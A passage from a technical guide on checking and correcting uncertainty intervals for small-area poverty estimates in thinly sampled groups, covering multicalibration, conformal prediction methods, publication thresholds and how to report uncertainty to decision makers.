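The worst group depends on the measure. The farming villages are worst by the share-weighted gap, but their intervals are nearly right. The hamlets are worst by the plain gap, but well-calibrated intervals would do as badly there 7% of the time. The herding settlements are worst by the measure in the last column, and they have a large gap and enough cases to show that it is real.

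### Evidence from the American Community Survey

Guy, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring multi-calibration*, developed this compromise for predicted probabilities. Instead of using bins, they sort a group's cases by predicted probability and find the range of probabilities over which the errors add up to the largest total. They divide that total by the group's total weight to get D, the group's calibration error. Its noise level under perfect calibration is

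σ = √( sum of p(1 − p)w² ) / (sum of w)

where w is the survey weight. Their metric is the largest value of D/σ over all groups, multiplied by σ for the whole population to put it back on a scale from 0 to 1. The formula for σ allows for unequal weights but assumes independent outcomes, so it is too small for clustered surveys.

A test of the metric used data on 134,094 Californian households from the 2019 American Community Survey, a large US household survey. A gradient boosting model predicted whether each household had a tablet computer, and software generated up to 1,000 groups by splitting the households at random on their characteristics. Recalibrating the model reduced its calibration error for the whole population from 5.7 points to 0.4, about what chance alone would produce. The multicalibration metric fell only from 5.7 to 1.7 points, which is still about six times the noise level.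 That is too much to attribute to chance even with 1,000 groups, so some groups still had badly calibrated predictions despite the low overall error.

The largest D, not divided by σ, was 41 points before recalibration and 53 after, so by this measure the model had become worse. Chance alone would produce about 20 points in the groups with these values, before accounting for their selection as the worst of up to 1,000.

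Dividing a gap by its noise still gives more weight to large groups. A group with 32 cases and 80% coverage would score 1.9 in the table, below the farming villages, whose gap is only one point. Guy and colleagues accept that their metric deals with the whole population first and with small groups only once overall calibration is good. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) separates whether an error is large from whether there is evidence for it. A 5-point error may be 20 times the noise in one test and twice the noise in another. For thinly sampled groups, an auditor should report the gap and its noise level side by side.

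### Choosing the groups

The auditor should list the groups to test before seeing the model's errors. Good candidates are groups that a programme will treat separately and groups where there is reason to expect the model to fail, such as districts without interviews. The auditor must be able to identify every member of each group in both the test data and the map. A short list also helps whoever has to fix the model later. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) shows that, with a fixed list of groups, halving a trained model's calibration error takes about four times as much data. If the list may grow as the target tightens, it can take about eight times as much.

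Groups too small to test should stay on the list, each listed with the smallest shortfall the test could have detected. Lum and colleagues warn that dropping these groups may marginalise their members further.

When places are grouped by their true wealth, even sound intervals miss more often among the poorest places, because predictions are pulled towards the average. Low coverage in that group therefore does not show that the intervals are wrong for places with the same predictor values.

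Sometimes the auditor doesn't know which groups to check. Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction*, train a classifier to predict from a case's characteristics whether its interval will contain the truth. If the classifier does better on held-out cases than always predicting 90%, coverage must vary. In a simulation with 1,500 test cases, coverage differed from 90% by an average of 9.8 points in one set of intervals and by 0 in another. The classifier estimated these differences as 9.1 and −0.5 points. The usual method, which groups similar cases and averages their coverage gaps, gave 1.6 and 1.4, so its results barely distinguished the two sets. If the search suggests a new group, the auditor should test that group on data the search didn't use.

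Combinations of groups need their own tests. Suppose rural women, urban women, rural men and urban men are equally numerous, and 90% intervals for an individual outcome such as literacy have actual coverage of 80%, 100%, 100% and 80%. Coverage is then 90% for women, men, rural people and urban people, so the fault shows up only when the combinations are tested. But two sexes, two types of area, five regions and three age bands make 60 combinations, and a test of 2,000 cases would have an average of only 33 in each. It is usually better to test the few combinations that matter to the programme.

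Overlap between groups can also make one fault look like several. For example, half the cases might be women, 70% rural, and 35% rural women. If coverage is 80% for rural women and 90% for everyone else, it is 83% for women overall and 85% for rural people overall, so an auditor could flag all three groups. Recalculating coverage for urban women and for rural men gives 90% in both, which shows that the fault is limited to rural women.

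## Can the intervals be corrected group by group?

Yes, if the analyst knows the true values for a large enough random sample of the group's people or places. Conformal prediction can then use that sample to adjust the group's intervals to reach the stated coverage, however poor the model is. But the correction is noisy when the sample is small, and with fewer than nine cases it cannot produce a finite 90% interval.

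### Split conformal prediction

The simplest form of the method works on top of any model. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) sets out the steps.

1. The analyst divides the labelled cases at random into a training set and a calibration set.
2. The analyst fits the model to the training set.
3. For each of the n calibration cases, the software records the absolute error, which is the distance between the prediction and the true value.
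4. It sorts the errors from smallest to largest and takes the one with rank k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where 1 − α is the stated confidence level. This error is the threshold, q.
5. The interval for a new case is its prediction plus or minus q.

With 99 calibration villages and a 90% level, q is the 90th smallest error. If the analyst draws a new village in the same way as the other 99, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so it has a 90% chance of being one of the 90 smallest. The coverage is therefore correct even if the errors do not follow a bell curve or the model is wrong, though a bad model gives wide intervals.

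The argument requires the calibration cases and the new case to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, as when all are random draws from one population. Coverage is then at least the stated level and, if no two errors are equal, at most 1/(n + 1) above it. Both limits apply to marginal coverage, so coverage in any one group can fall outside them.

### Intervals that vary in width

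Split conformal intervals all have the same width, which wastes precision where outcomes are easy to predict. Romano, Patterson and Candès (2019), in *Conformalized Quantile Regression*, start instead from a model that estimates the 5th and 95th percentiles of the outcome for each case. For a calibration case with true value y, the error score is

E = the larger of (lower end − y) and (y − upper end)

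The score is positive if y lies outside the interval and negative if it lies inside. The software finds the threshold among these scores by the same rank rule and moves both ends of every interval outwards by that amount, or inwards if the threshold is negative. In a simulation where the spread of outcomes varied greatly, the adjusted intervals had an average length of 1.99, compared with 2.91 for the constant-width method, and both covered about 91% of cases. Pettersson and colleagues' correction to their African wealth map uses the same kind of adjustment.

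The guarantee still holds only on average across the population. A percentile model can widen its intervals where outcomes appear harder to predict, but nothing ensures that it widens them enough in any one group.

Romano and colleagues also describe a version with a separate threshold for each end of the interval, which limits misses above and below it independently. This is useful for the poorest places, where nearly all the misses are in one direction.

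### A separate threshold for each group

The direct remedy is to run the calibration step within each group, which statisticians call Mondrian conformal prediction. Romano, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *With Malice Towards None*, combine it with percentile models and prove that coverage is at least the stated level in every group on a list, whatever the model and the sample size. Only the threshold has to come from the group, so the analyst can still train one model on everyone's data, which is usually the only practical choice for a thinly sampled group.

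Suppose a thinly sampled group makes up 15% of districts, and the model's errors have a standard deviation of 15 points there and 8.8 points elsewhere. With plenty of calibration data, a single threshold for 90% intervals would be about 16.1 points, which would give 72% coverage in the thinly sampled group and 93% in the other districts. Separate thresholds of 24.7 points for the thinly sampled group and 14.5 points for the other districts would give 90% coverage in both.

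A group threshold can repair coverage even when the intervals have the wrong centre, but it does so by widening them. If the small group's true poverty rates are also 10 points higher than predicted on average, its threshold rises to 29.6 points, and its estimates are still 10 points too low. With a separate threshold for each end, the interval runs from 14.7 points below the estimate to 34.7 above it, which is about 10 points narrower and shows the user which way the model errs.

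Romano and colleagues regard unequal interval widths as informative. A much wider interval for one group means that the model's predictions for that group are less certain, which is a reason to collect more data on it.

### How many labelled cases a group needs

The threshold is finite only if the rank k is no larger than the number of calibration cases. With eight cases and a 90% level, k is nine, but there are only eight errors to rank, so the threshold is infinite and the interval contains every possible value. *Class Adaptive Conformal Training* (2026), which deals with the same problem for rare categories, states that the threshold is infinite when a group has fewer than 1/α − 1 cases. A 90% interval therefore needs at least nine cases, and a 95% interval needs at least 19.

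With nine cases, the interval is finite but unreliable, because its width depends on the largest of the nine errors. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 points, that largest error could easily be 16 points or 41.

The guarantee is an average over the calibration sets the analyst might have drawn. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains that the realised coverage from any one set is somewhat above or below the target. With n cases and rank k, realised coverage follows a Beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k. The table shows the effect on nominal 90% intervals.

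| Calibration cases in the group | Error used as threshold | Standard deviation of realised coverage | Chance that realised coverage is below 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Largest | 9.0 points | 23% |
| 32 | 30th smallest | 4.9 points | 12% |
| 100 | 91st smallest | 3.0 points | 6% |
| 355 | 321st smallest | 1.6 points | 0.2% |

*A Gentle Introduction* says about 1,000 cases are enough for most purposes, but few thinly sampled groups will have that many. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) argues that the usual guarantee is a poor guide to the coverage a user of a small dataset will actually get, and proposes a modified method. An analyst can also set a stricter threshold by choosing a larger error from the sample. With 32 cases, using the largest error as the threshold gives 97% confidence that realised coverage is at least 90%, but coverage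 is then 97% on average and the intervals are correspondingly wide.

### Why no method can guarantee coverage for every case

Correct coverage for each village, given all its predictor values, would be better still, but Barber and colleagues restate a proof that no useful method can guarantee this. If a method guarantees 90% coverage at every combination of predictor values, for every possible population, its intervals must have infinite expected width at almost all of those combinations.

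The reason is that predictors such as rainfall and distance to a road vary continuously, so no two villages have exactly the same values. The data therefore cannot show how outcomes vary at one exact combination of values. Without assuming that similar villages have similar outcomes, the analyst cannot rule out any outcome there. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (2012), one of the papers behind this result, recommends aiming for approximate validity.

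A natural compromise is to require 90% coverage in every group that makes up at least 5% of the population, without listing the groups. A crude way to achieve this is to use 99.5% intervals. If their marginal coverage is correct, they miss 0.5% of all cases, so even if every miss fell in one group with 5% of the population, that group's coverage would be 90%. But these intervals are about 1.7 times as wide as 90% intervals if errors follow a bell curve, and they need at least 199 calibration cases. Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do substantially better.

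Group-specific thresholds can work because the impossibility results do not apply to a short list of groups that the analyst names in advance. When groups overlap, the analyst can give a rural household headed by a woman the wider of the "rural" and "female-headed" intervals, which protects both groups but makes coverage higher than necessary. *Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control* (2026) compares two ways of keeping exact guarantees for overlapping groups and finds that neither is better in all cases. Both depend on how many calibration cases each group has.

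### Survey data are not exchangeable

Household surveys violate the assumption behind all these guarantees because they select households with unequal probabilities, in clusters and within strata. In *Design-based conformal prediction*, Wieczorek (2023) worked out which survey designs still allow a guarantee.

Unequal selection probabilities are the easiest to handle. The software gives each calibration error its survey weight, gives the new case the weight it would have had in the survey, and treats the new case's error as infinite. It then sorts the errors from smallest to largest and sets the threshold at the error where the running total of weights reaches 90% of the sum. This method is exact for sampling with replacement and probably close for real surveys, which take a small share of the population without replacement. But if the new case accounts for more than 10% of the total weight,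 its interval is infinite. For example, 15 calibration villages with a weight of 500 each are too few for a new village with a weight of 1,000.

Strata are also manageable, since the analyst can calibrate each one separately, which is the group-specific method again.

Intervals are harder to correct when the sample is clustered. If planners chose the clusters with equal probabilities, the analyst can keep one random household from each, and these households are exchangeable with a household from a new cluster. A group with 150 interviews in six villages then has only six calibration cases, and a 90% interval needs at least nine. Repeating the selection many times and combining the results uses more of the data but lowers the guaranteed coverage of a nominal 90% interval to 80%, although actual coverage is usually close to 90%. The DHS and most other household surveys draw clusters with unequal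 probabilities, a case Wieczorek leaves to future research.

Each case in a satellite map is a whole village, so the clustering of households matters less. But weighting cannot correct for places that had no chance of being selected, so a threshold set using the rest of the country carries no guarantee there.

### Group thresholds in an American survey

In their study of American survey respondents, Rafe and Das also tested whether group-specific thresholds help when groups are small. Respondents rated on a five-point scale whether they expected artificial intelligence to have a positive or negative effect. For each of 100 random splits, Rafe and Das trained models on 1,834 people, calibrated on 1,383 and tested on 1,374. Each of the 12 groups had between 32 and 355 calibration cases.

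They compared a common threshold, a separate threshold for each group, and a version that shrinks each group's threshold towards the common one. The shrunken version gives a group's own threshold a weight of n / (n + 50), which is 0.39 for the smallest group and 0.88 for the largest. It has no formal guarantee. The table shows the results for their best model, with nominal 90% ranges.

| Threshold | Average gap between best- and worst-covered group | Lowest and highest group coverage, averaged over splits | Average number of answers in the range |
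|---|---|---|---|
| One for everyone | 13.5 points | 86.7% to 92.3% | 3.24 |
| One per group | 14.7 points | 89.7% to 93.5% | 3.28 |
| Group thresholds, shrunk | 13.3 points | 89.5% to 92.9% | 3.25 |

Marginal coverage was between 90.5% and 90.8% in all three cases. Group-specific calibration made the gap wider and the intervals longer, so Rafe and Das conclude that it is not a dependable remedy. Two other versions of the outcome gave the same result. For a yes-or-no question about trust, the gap rose from 15.6 to 18.7 points.

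Chance explains most of the apparent contradiction between the second and third columns. The gap in the second column is the average of 100 gaps, each from small test groups. Even if every group had true coverage of 90%, groups of these sizes would produce a gap of roughly 12 points. That is a rough estimate from the group sizes, not a figure from Rafe and Das. Survey weights would raise the expected gap somewhat, and the way the researchers balanced their splits would lower it. Without weights in the evaluation, the measured gap with a common threshold was 11.5 points.

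Averaging each group's coverage over the 100 splits before comparing groups removes most of this noise. By that measure, group thresholds narrowed the spread between groups from 5.6 points to 3.8, and shrinkage narrowed it to 3.4. Coverage for Black college graduates, the worst-covered group, rose from 86.7% to 92.5%. The group thresholds therefore got coverage right on average, as the theory predicts.

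The researchers' warning still matters to anyone who has only one calibration set. Black college graduates had about 45 calibration cases, so realised coverage with their own threshold has a standard deviation of about 4 points, which is larger than the 3.3-point shortfall the threshold was meant to correct. Their own threshold also widened their ranges by 0.44 answers on average, compared with 0.16 for the shrunken threshold. Shrinkage looks like the sensible choice for groups of this size, although one opinion survey is weak evidence for a rule about poverty maps.

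Rafe and Das also used survey weights to calibrate the group thresholds, and this version performed worst. The gap rose to 17.7 points and marginal coverage fell to 89.8%. Unequal weights reduce the effective number of cases behind each threshold, which probably made the thresholds for small groups even noisier. Their version differs from Wieczorek's method, which is for a single population, so it doesn't test his guarantee.

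Other results are more favourable. *Moment-Calibrated Conformal Prediction with Side Information* (2026) measured how far coverage within groups was from the target in three datasets, over 200 splits each. Separate thresholds for each group reduced this error in all three. The error was between 0.035 and 0.068 with a common threshold, and about 0.02 with group thresholds that also used unlabelled cases.

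When groups are too small to have their own thresholds, an analyst can pool groups with similar errors. *Class Adaptive Conformal Training* describes a method that does this and uses the common threshold for any group too small to assign to a pool. Remote herding districts, for example, could share a threshold with one another instead of with towns. The coverage guarantee would apply only to the pool as a whole, so one unusual district could still have poor coverage.

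### Covering a household and covering a district

A conformal interval covers the kind of value the analyst used to calibrate it. If the calibration cases are households, the interval is for a new household, not the district's average.

Suppose a district's average asset score is 40 and its households have a standard deviation of 20. A 90% interval for one new household runs from about 7 to 73, and interviewing more households will not make it much narrower, because households differ that much. A 90% interval for the average, based on 100 independent interviews, runs from about 37 to 43. A programme that chooses districts needs the interval for the average, because the household interval is so wide that all districts would look much alike.

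Bersson and Hoff developed regions for the first purpose. To decide whether a value belongs in an area's region, their method proceeds as follows.

1. It adds the candidate value to the area's n observed values.
2. It scores all n + 1 values by how plausible each one is under a working model, such as a Fay-Herriot model that uses data from other areas.
3. It calculates the share of the n + 1 values that score no higher than the candidate.
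4. It keeps the candidate if that share is greater than α.

The coverage guarantee holds in each area separately, even if the working model is wrong. Ordinary shrinkage intervals have no such guarantee. The regions are narrower when the working model is good and wider when it is bad. In a simulation with three observations and a model that predicted the area's mean exactly, the regions were 17.6% narrower than those from a method that used no outside information.

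Bersson and Hoff applied the method to radon levels in 919 homes across 85 Minnesota counties, 46% of which had five or fewer sampled homes. Information from other areas narrowed the regions in 68.3% of counties. But the confidence levels had to be modest, between 67% and 80%, because this information does not reduce the number of cases that a conformal region needs. With five homes, a finite region cannot have a confidence level above 83%. The method also assumes that the households in an area are exchangeable, which is doubtful when they all live in one or two villages.

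Intervals for an area's own value are harder to justify without assumptions. *Distribution-Free Conditional Median Inference* (2021) proves that, without assumptions, an interval for the median outcome among cases with given predictors is as hard to obtain as one for a new case. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) lists similar results for the mean.

Zhang and Tuoto (2026), in *Conformal confidence intervals with an application to small area estimation*, avoid this problem by accepting average coverage and using the area's direct estimate. For each sampled area, they randomly split the other areas into a training half and a calibration half and fit a regression to the training half. They centre the interval midway between the area's direct estimate and the regression's prediction for it. To set the half-width, they calculate half the distance between the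 direct estimate and the prediction for each calibration area, then take a high-ranking value.

If sampling errors are symmetric, a direct estimate 4 points above the truth is as likely as one 4 points below it. The truth lies inside the interval exactly when this mirror-image estimate, equally far from the truth on the other side, is close enough to the prediction. The mirror image is as likely to be that close as the real estimate is, so coverage is correct. Coverage is also correct if the predictions are exactly right, even without symmetric errors. The analyst never has to estimate a sampling variance, which avoids the problem of small samples whose estimated variance is zero.

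Zhang and Tuoto tested the method on commuting rates in 164 municipalities in Tuscany. They built five artificial populations that differed in how informative the predictor was, and simulated 1,000 sets of direct estimates for each. The nominal level was 95.1%.

| Interval | Coverage | Average half-width (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal | 95.1% in all five | 2.3 to 4.6 |
| Fay-Herriot, unbiased sampling variances | 86.3% to 98.8% | 1.4 to 2.9 |
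| Fay-Herriot, variances that ignore the survey design | 65.4% to 69.1% | 1.4 to 1.6 |
| Direct estimate, unbiased sampling variances | 94.1% to 94.8% | 3.6 |

The conformal intervals were about 50% wider than the Fay-Herriot ones, but the Fay-Herriot intervals were often too narrow. Fay-Herriot did better when the researchers dropped the predictor and used only an overall average. Its coverage was then 95.0% to 95.4% with a half-width of 3.5 points, while the conformal half-width was 8.2 to 9.5 points. Without a good predictor, the conformal method still has to centre its intervals halfway towards a poor guess.

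The method's coverage, like that of ordinary shrinkage, is only an average over areas. An agency could run the method separately for a thinly sampled group, but about half of the group's sampled areas would go to calibration, and the group would need at least 40 sampled areas in total for a 95% interval.

Neither method works for unsampled areas, since both need data from the area itself. There an agency can use split conformal prediction, with the direct estimates from sampled areas as calibration values. The resulting intervals are for the direct estimate a survey would have produced, including its sampling error, so they are wider than intervals for the true rate. If the model's standard error is 5.1 points and that of the direct estimates is 8 points, a 90% interval is plus or minus 15.6 points instead of the 8.4 needed for the true rate. The extra width is a safety margin, since the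 interval would still contain the true rate 90% of the time if the model's error were nearly twice as large in unsampled areas as in sampled ones.

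## How should the uncertainty be reported to decision makers?

An agency that publishes an estimate for a thinly sampled group should give a numerical interval, report how often such intervals have contained the true value in that group, and list the uses the estimate cannot support. Many statistical offices instead apply a publication threshold. Such thresholds work reasonably well for direct estimates, but badly when a model supplies its own margin of error.

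### Publication thresholds

Most thresholds limit the coefficient of variation (CV), which is the standard error divided by the estimate. A poverty rate of 40% with a standard error of 8 points has a CV of 20%. According to *Small Area Estimation for Poverty Mapping*, every office sets its own limit. Merfeld and colleagues put typical national limits between 15% and 25%.

Offices also treat figures above the limit differently. Under Statistics Canada's *Quality level guidelines based on the CV of a particular estimate*, a figure needs no warning if its CV is 16.5% or less. Between 16.6% and 33.3%, it gets the letter M and a caution about its error. The Census Bureau's *Statistical Quality Standard F1* treats sampling error as a serious problem when the CV is above 30% for most of a product's key estimates. The Bureau can still release the product if it warns users and gives a reason, such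 as that knowing a figure is extremely high may be useful. Because the rule applies only when most key estimates are above 30%, a product can pass even if the figure for every remote district is above it.

The UK's Office for National Statistics converts its CV limit into a minimum number of respondents:

minimum count = design effect / CV²

The design effect here is the factor by which the survey design inflates the variance, and it equals the square of Deft. With a limit of 20%, the minimum is 25 people if the design effect is 1 and 50 if clustering doubles the variance. The office shades figures based on 3 to 25 people and suppresses those based on fewer than three, mainly to protect privacy.

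Parker, Talih and Malec (2017), in *National Center for Health Statistics Data Presentation Standards for Proportions*, set out a rule for US health data that relies on intervals instead. The agency suppresses a percentage if it rests on fewer than 30 interviews, or on fewer than 30 after dividing by the design effect. It also suppresses any percentage whose 95% interval is at least 30 points wide, or is between 5 and 30 points wide and wider than 130% of the estimate. A reviewer must check any figure with fewer than eight degrees of freedom, because its standard error is unreliable. The degrees of freedom are usually the number of clusters minus the number of strata, so a group with six clusters in two strata has four.

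### Where the coefficient of variation misleads

The CV is the standard error divided by the estimate, so it becomes very large when the poverty rate is near zero and small when the rate is high. If one district has an estimated poverty rate of 4% with a standard error of 1 point, and another has a rate of 60% with a standard error of 8 points, their CVs are 25% and 13%. Under Statistics Canada's rule, an agency would flag the first estimate and publish the second without a warning. Under the US health rule, it would publish the first, whose interval is only about 4 points wide, and suppress the second, whose interval runs from about 44% to 76%. The health rule is the better guide here, since an error of 16 points in a very poor district matters far more to an anti-poverty programme than an error of 2 points in a rich one.

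The CV also depends on which side of the poverty line the table counts. If 10% of people are poor, with a standard error of 3 points, the CV is 30%. For the 90% who are not poor, the standard error is the same but the CV is about 3%. For this reason, Merfeld and colleagues warn that the CV can mislead near zero or one, although they value it because it does not depend on the units of measurement. It does depend on where the scale starts. Many asset indices have an average of zero, so the CV of an average district is infinite or close to it.

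### When the model supplies the standard error

Under the World Bank's guidelines, small-area estimates should come with valid measures of precision. Analysts usually take the standard error from a parametric bootstrap. This standard error does not account for errors in the model's assumptions or, according to the UN primer by Merfeld and colleagues, for uncertainty in the model's estimated parameters.

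A threshold on such a CV can favour a method that understates its error. In the Tanzanian test by Masaki and colleagues, the empirical best predictor and the Fay-Herriot model were about equally accurate, but their reported errors were about 3.3 and 6.0 points. For a district with a poverty rate of 20%, those errors give CVs of 16.5% and 30%, so the Fay-Herriot estimate would get Statistics Canada's warning and the predictor's estimate would fall just below the threshold for one. The predictor's actual error was 5.3 points, which gives a CV of about 27%.

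Acero, Molina and Marín (2026), in *Small area estimation of general indicators in off-census years*, found that purely model-based error estimates are biased when analysts replace an outdated census with a large survey, because these estimates do not include the uncertainty in that survey. The researchers propose an estimate of total error that corrects this bias.

An office can reduce the problem by adjusting the standard error before it applies the threshold. In the Tanzanian test, the predictor's standard errors needed to be 1.9 times as large to give 95% coverage. Applying that factor raises the CV in the example to 31%, so the figure would carry a warning. The factor should come from tests in the group concerned, since a national one could be too small for remote districts.

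### Suppress or publish?

A strict threshold for publishing estimates leaves the most blanks where information is scarcest. In Malawi, 121 of the 420 traditional authorities had no interviews, and half of the others had 32 or fewer. If clustering doubles the variance, the US rule requires at least 60 interviews, so it would leave at least 64% of these areas without a published direct estimate. An official looking for places in need may then overlook them. Filling the blanks with model estimates avoids this, but gives the official precise-looking figures where the intervals are least reliable.

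Parker's presentation *NCHS Data Presentation Standards for Rates and Counts* (2022) gives reasons for and against withholding imprecise estimates. Some formats, such as infographics, have no room for standard errors, and misread figures can damage trust in an agency. But an imprecise estimate can still be informative, and small groups may never meet the usual standards even though people making decisions about them need data.

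For example, if 18 of 24 independently sampled households in a district are poor, the estimate is 75% and the exact 95% interval runs from 53% to 90%. The US health rule would suppress this figure because it is based on fewer than 30 interviews. Yet if the national poverty rate is 30%, the interviews are strong evidence that the district is much poorer than average. The agency allows its analysts to publish such a figure in reports that examine estimates one by one, with a footnote marking it as unreliable.

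Parker and colleagues suggest combining groups or years to get more stable estimates. This works when the combined groups are alike. Merging a herding district with a neighboring farming district would narrow the interval, but the average would describe neither district.

Agencies also suppress figures to protect privacy. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce barred the Census Bureau from adding random noise to its published statistics for this purpose. Jarosz, Lee and Dick (2026), in *How Will Methodology Restrictions Affect Demographic and Economic Data?*, report that this leaves mainly suppression and coarser categories, and they expect severe losses in small-area and rural statistics. The Bureau's model-based income and poverty estimates are not due to change for now. Statistics Canada had no official guidance on confidentiality for model-based estimates, according to Tang (2025),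 in *Statistical Disclosure Control Analysis for Small Area Estimation*. A blank cell can mean either an imprecise figure or a confidential one, so a footnote should give the reason.

For thinly sampled groups, publishing an estimate with a clear flag is usually better than suppressing it, provided the agency has tested the uncertainty intervals. If it has not, it should state in the flag that their reliability is unknown.

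### Four ways to show the same uncertainty

Suppose a ministry has poverty estimates for five districts and wants to know which have rates above 40%. Districts B and D are thinly sampled. The table assumes that the errors are independent and normally distributed, with the standard errors shown.

| District | Estimated poverty rate | Standard error (points) | 90% interval | Chance that the rate is above 40% | Chance of being one of the two poorest |
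|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 52% | 4 | 45% to 59% | over 99% | 93% |
| B | 46% | 10 | 30% to 62% | 73% | 54% |
| C | 43% | 3 | 38% to 48% | 84% | 28% |
| D | 38% | 12 | 18% to 58% | 43% | 24% |
| E | 30% | 3 | 25% to 35% | under 1% | under 1% |

An **interval** is the most flexible format, because a reader can compare it with any poverty line or budget rule. But a reader who sees that the intervals for districts B and C overlap learns little about which is poorer. The chance that it is B is about 61%.

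The probability that a district is above a threshold is called an exceedance probability. It is easy to use when a programme has a fixed cutoff, and it shows that C is more likely than B to be above 40%, even though B has the higher estimate. It does not show how far above the cutoff a district might be, and it carries over any overconfidence in the standard error. If the true standard error is twice the reported one, a stated chance of 95% is really about 79%.

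If the ministry's map hides every district whose interval is more than 25 points wide, B and D disappear. That prevents false precision, but it also hides a district with a 73% chance of being above the cutoff. It would be better to keep the two districts' colour and add hatching. Alternatively, the map could show three classes, with A and C as probably above 40%, E as probably below, and B and D as unclear. Places unlike any in the training data need a different symbol, because their intervals may be wrong even when they are narrow.

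**Uncertainty about ranks.** To calculate the last column, an analyst draws a possible rate for every district, ranks the districts and repeats this thousands of times. B is well ahead of C in that column but behind C on exceedance probability. The two formats measure different things, so the ministry should choose the one that matches its rule for allocating aid. The analyst also has to allow for errors that districts share. If a model's estimates are 5 points too low across a region, the ranks within that region don't change, but the intervals and exceedance probabilities are all wrong.

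### Does stating uncertainty lower trust?

Experiments suggest that giving a numerical range reduces readers' trust in a figure only slightly, and less than vague wording does. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this in five experiments with 5,780 people.

In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in the UK, tigers in India or global warming. One group saw only the estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Another also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and a third read that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". On a scale from 1 to 7, average trust in the number was 4.5 with the estimate alone, 4.3 with the range and 3.5 with the verbal statement. The difference between the estimate alone and the range was not statistically significant.

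Van der Bles and colleagues combined four experiments and found that a range next to an estimate lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations, while an explicit verbal statement of uncertainty lowered it by 0.55. The range had practically no effect on trust in the people who produced the number. Attitudes to immigration did not change how people reacted to uncertainty about migration figures.

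In the fifth experiment, 1,531 readers on the BBC News website answered questions about a real article on unemployment. Some saw a rate of 3.9%, and others saw "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". Readers who saw the range judged the figure less certain but trusted it and the statisticians about as much as the others did.

The word "estimated" alone did not make people see a number as more uncertain. A range without a central estimate conveyed uncertainty but lowered trust in the number, while including the central estimate avoided a significant loss of trust. An agency that publishes only a range to avoid false precision may therefore lose some credibility.

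Van der Bles and colleagues found that making the range half or twice as wide had no significant effect on how uncertain people thought the number was. Readers without a point of comparison may treat a margin of 3 points much like a margin of 12, and are unlikely to notice when an interval is too narrow. An exceedance probability or a note such as "too uncertain to tell whether this district is poorer than average" would probably help, because readers would not have to interpret the width themselves. The probability should be a number, since Van der Bles and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people interpreted words such as "likely" in very different ways.

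*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2021) describes a growing body of research in which openness about statistical uncertainty did not undermine credibility. It examines the same question in the context of the COVID-19 pandemic, using an international survey experiment with 10,519 people.

The evidence is weaker for officials who allocate money. The 2020 experiments tested members of the public, mostly with well-known national statistics. The unemployment range extended only 5% on either side of the estimate, while the interval for district D extends about 50%. A ministry could run a similar experiment cheaply by giving its own staff the same district estimates in different formats and comparing which districts they choose.

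### A reporting sheet for one estimate

The United Nations Statistics Division's *Small area estimation for SDGs* recommends that, when communicating model-based figures, an office explain why it used a model and how the method differs from direct estimates. A one-page sheet can do this for a single figure, with a technical report for specialists.

The example below uses the district from the earlier explanation of shrinkage, where a few interviews gave a direct estimate of 60%, the regression predicted 35%, and the combined estimate was 43%. The test results are invented.

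| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Estimate | 43% of people live below the national poverty line |
| Survey data from the district | 1 cluster, 25 households |
| Survey data from the group | 38 clusters in 32 remote districts |
| Share of the figure that is model prediction | 69% |
| Interval reported by the model | 26% to 59%, nominal level 95% |
| Measured coverage in the group | 81% (26 of 32 districts) |
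| How the agency tested it | A survey simulated from the last census, using an asset-based poverty measure. With only 32 districts, true coverage could be between 64% and 93% |
| Interval adjusted to match the test | 18% to 67% |
| Coefficient of variation | 19% as reported by the model, 29% after adjustment |
| Known direction of bias | Probably too low. The true rate was above the interval in 5 of the 6 districts where it missed |
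| Uses the figure does not support | Ranking the district against others with similar estimates, comparing women with men, choosing villages within the district, measuring change since the last map |

The share of model prediction is 1 − γ, where γ is the weight on the direct estimate, so it is 100% in a district without interviews. The adjusted interval is about 1.5 times as wide as the original because, if errors follow a bell curve, raising coverage from 81% to 95% requires that much widening. The adjustment also raises the coefficient of variation (CV) from just below a 20% publication limit to well above it. Nearly all the misses were in one direction, so an agency with more test cases should extend the upper end of the interval further than the lower end.

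The entry for bias should include the cause if the agency knows it. For a city in Mozambique mapped with the 2007 census, the entry could read "poverty estimate probably too high because the census is out of date". If the agency has not measured coverage in the group, the coverage entry should read "not tested" rather than give the national figure.

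## How should a programme decide when its estimates are uncertain?

A programme should pay or refuse a place based on an estimate only when the estimate's interval lies clearly on one side of the cut-off. Otherwise, it should find out more before refusing the place, because a small error near the cut-off can make a place lose the whole benefit.

Suppose a programme pays districts with poverty rates above 40%, and two districts both have a true rate of 45%. The well-surveyed district's estimate has a standard error of 3 points and a 5% chance of falling below 40%. The thinly sampled district's estimate has a standard error of 10 points and a 31% chance of falling below 40%. If the model also pulls the second estimate 5 points towards a lower average, that chance rises to 50%. A district with a true rate of 70% would almost certainly qualify in every case. *Decision Making with Differential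 Privacy under a Fairness Lens* (2021) found the same pattern after adding random noise to US census counts, with the noise changing decisions more often for places nearer the cut-off.

The choice of model can also move a place across the cut-off. *Mitigating Allocative Tradeoffs and Harms in an Environmental Justice Data Tool* audits the index California uses to direct public money to disadvantaged neighbourhoods and finds it highly sensitive to subjective design choices.

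### Classifying only the clear cases

Pettersson and colleagues developed a method for this problem, called conformalized thresholding, and tested it on their African asset map. It labels each neighbourhood as below the poverty line, above it or undecided. The user sets one cap on the share of poor neighbourhoods wrongly labelled as above the line and another on the share of other neighbourhoods wrongly labelled as below it. Both caps can be set at 5%, for example.

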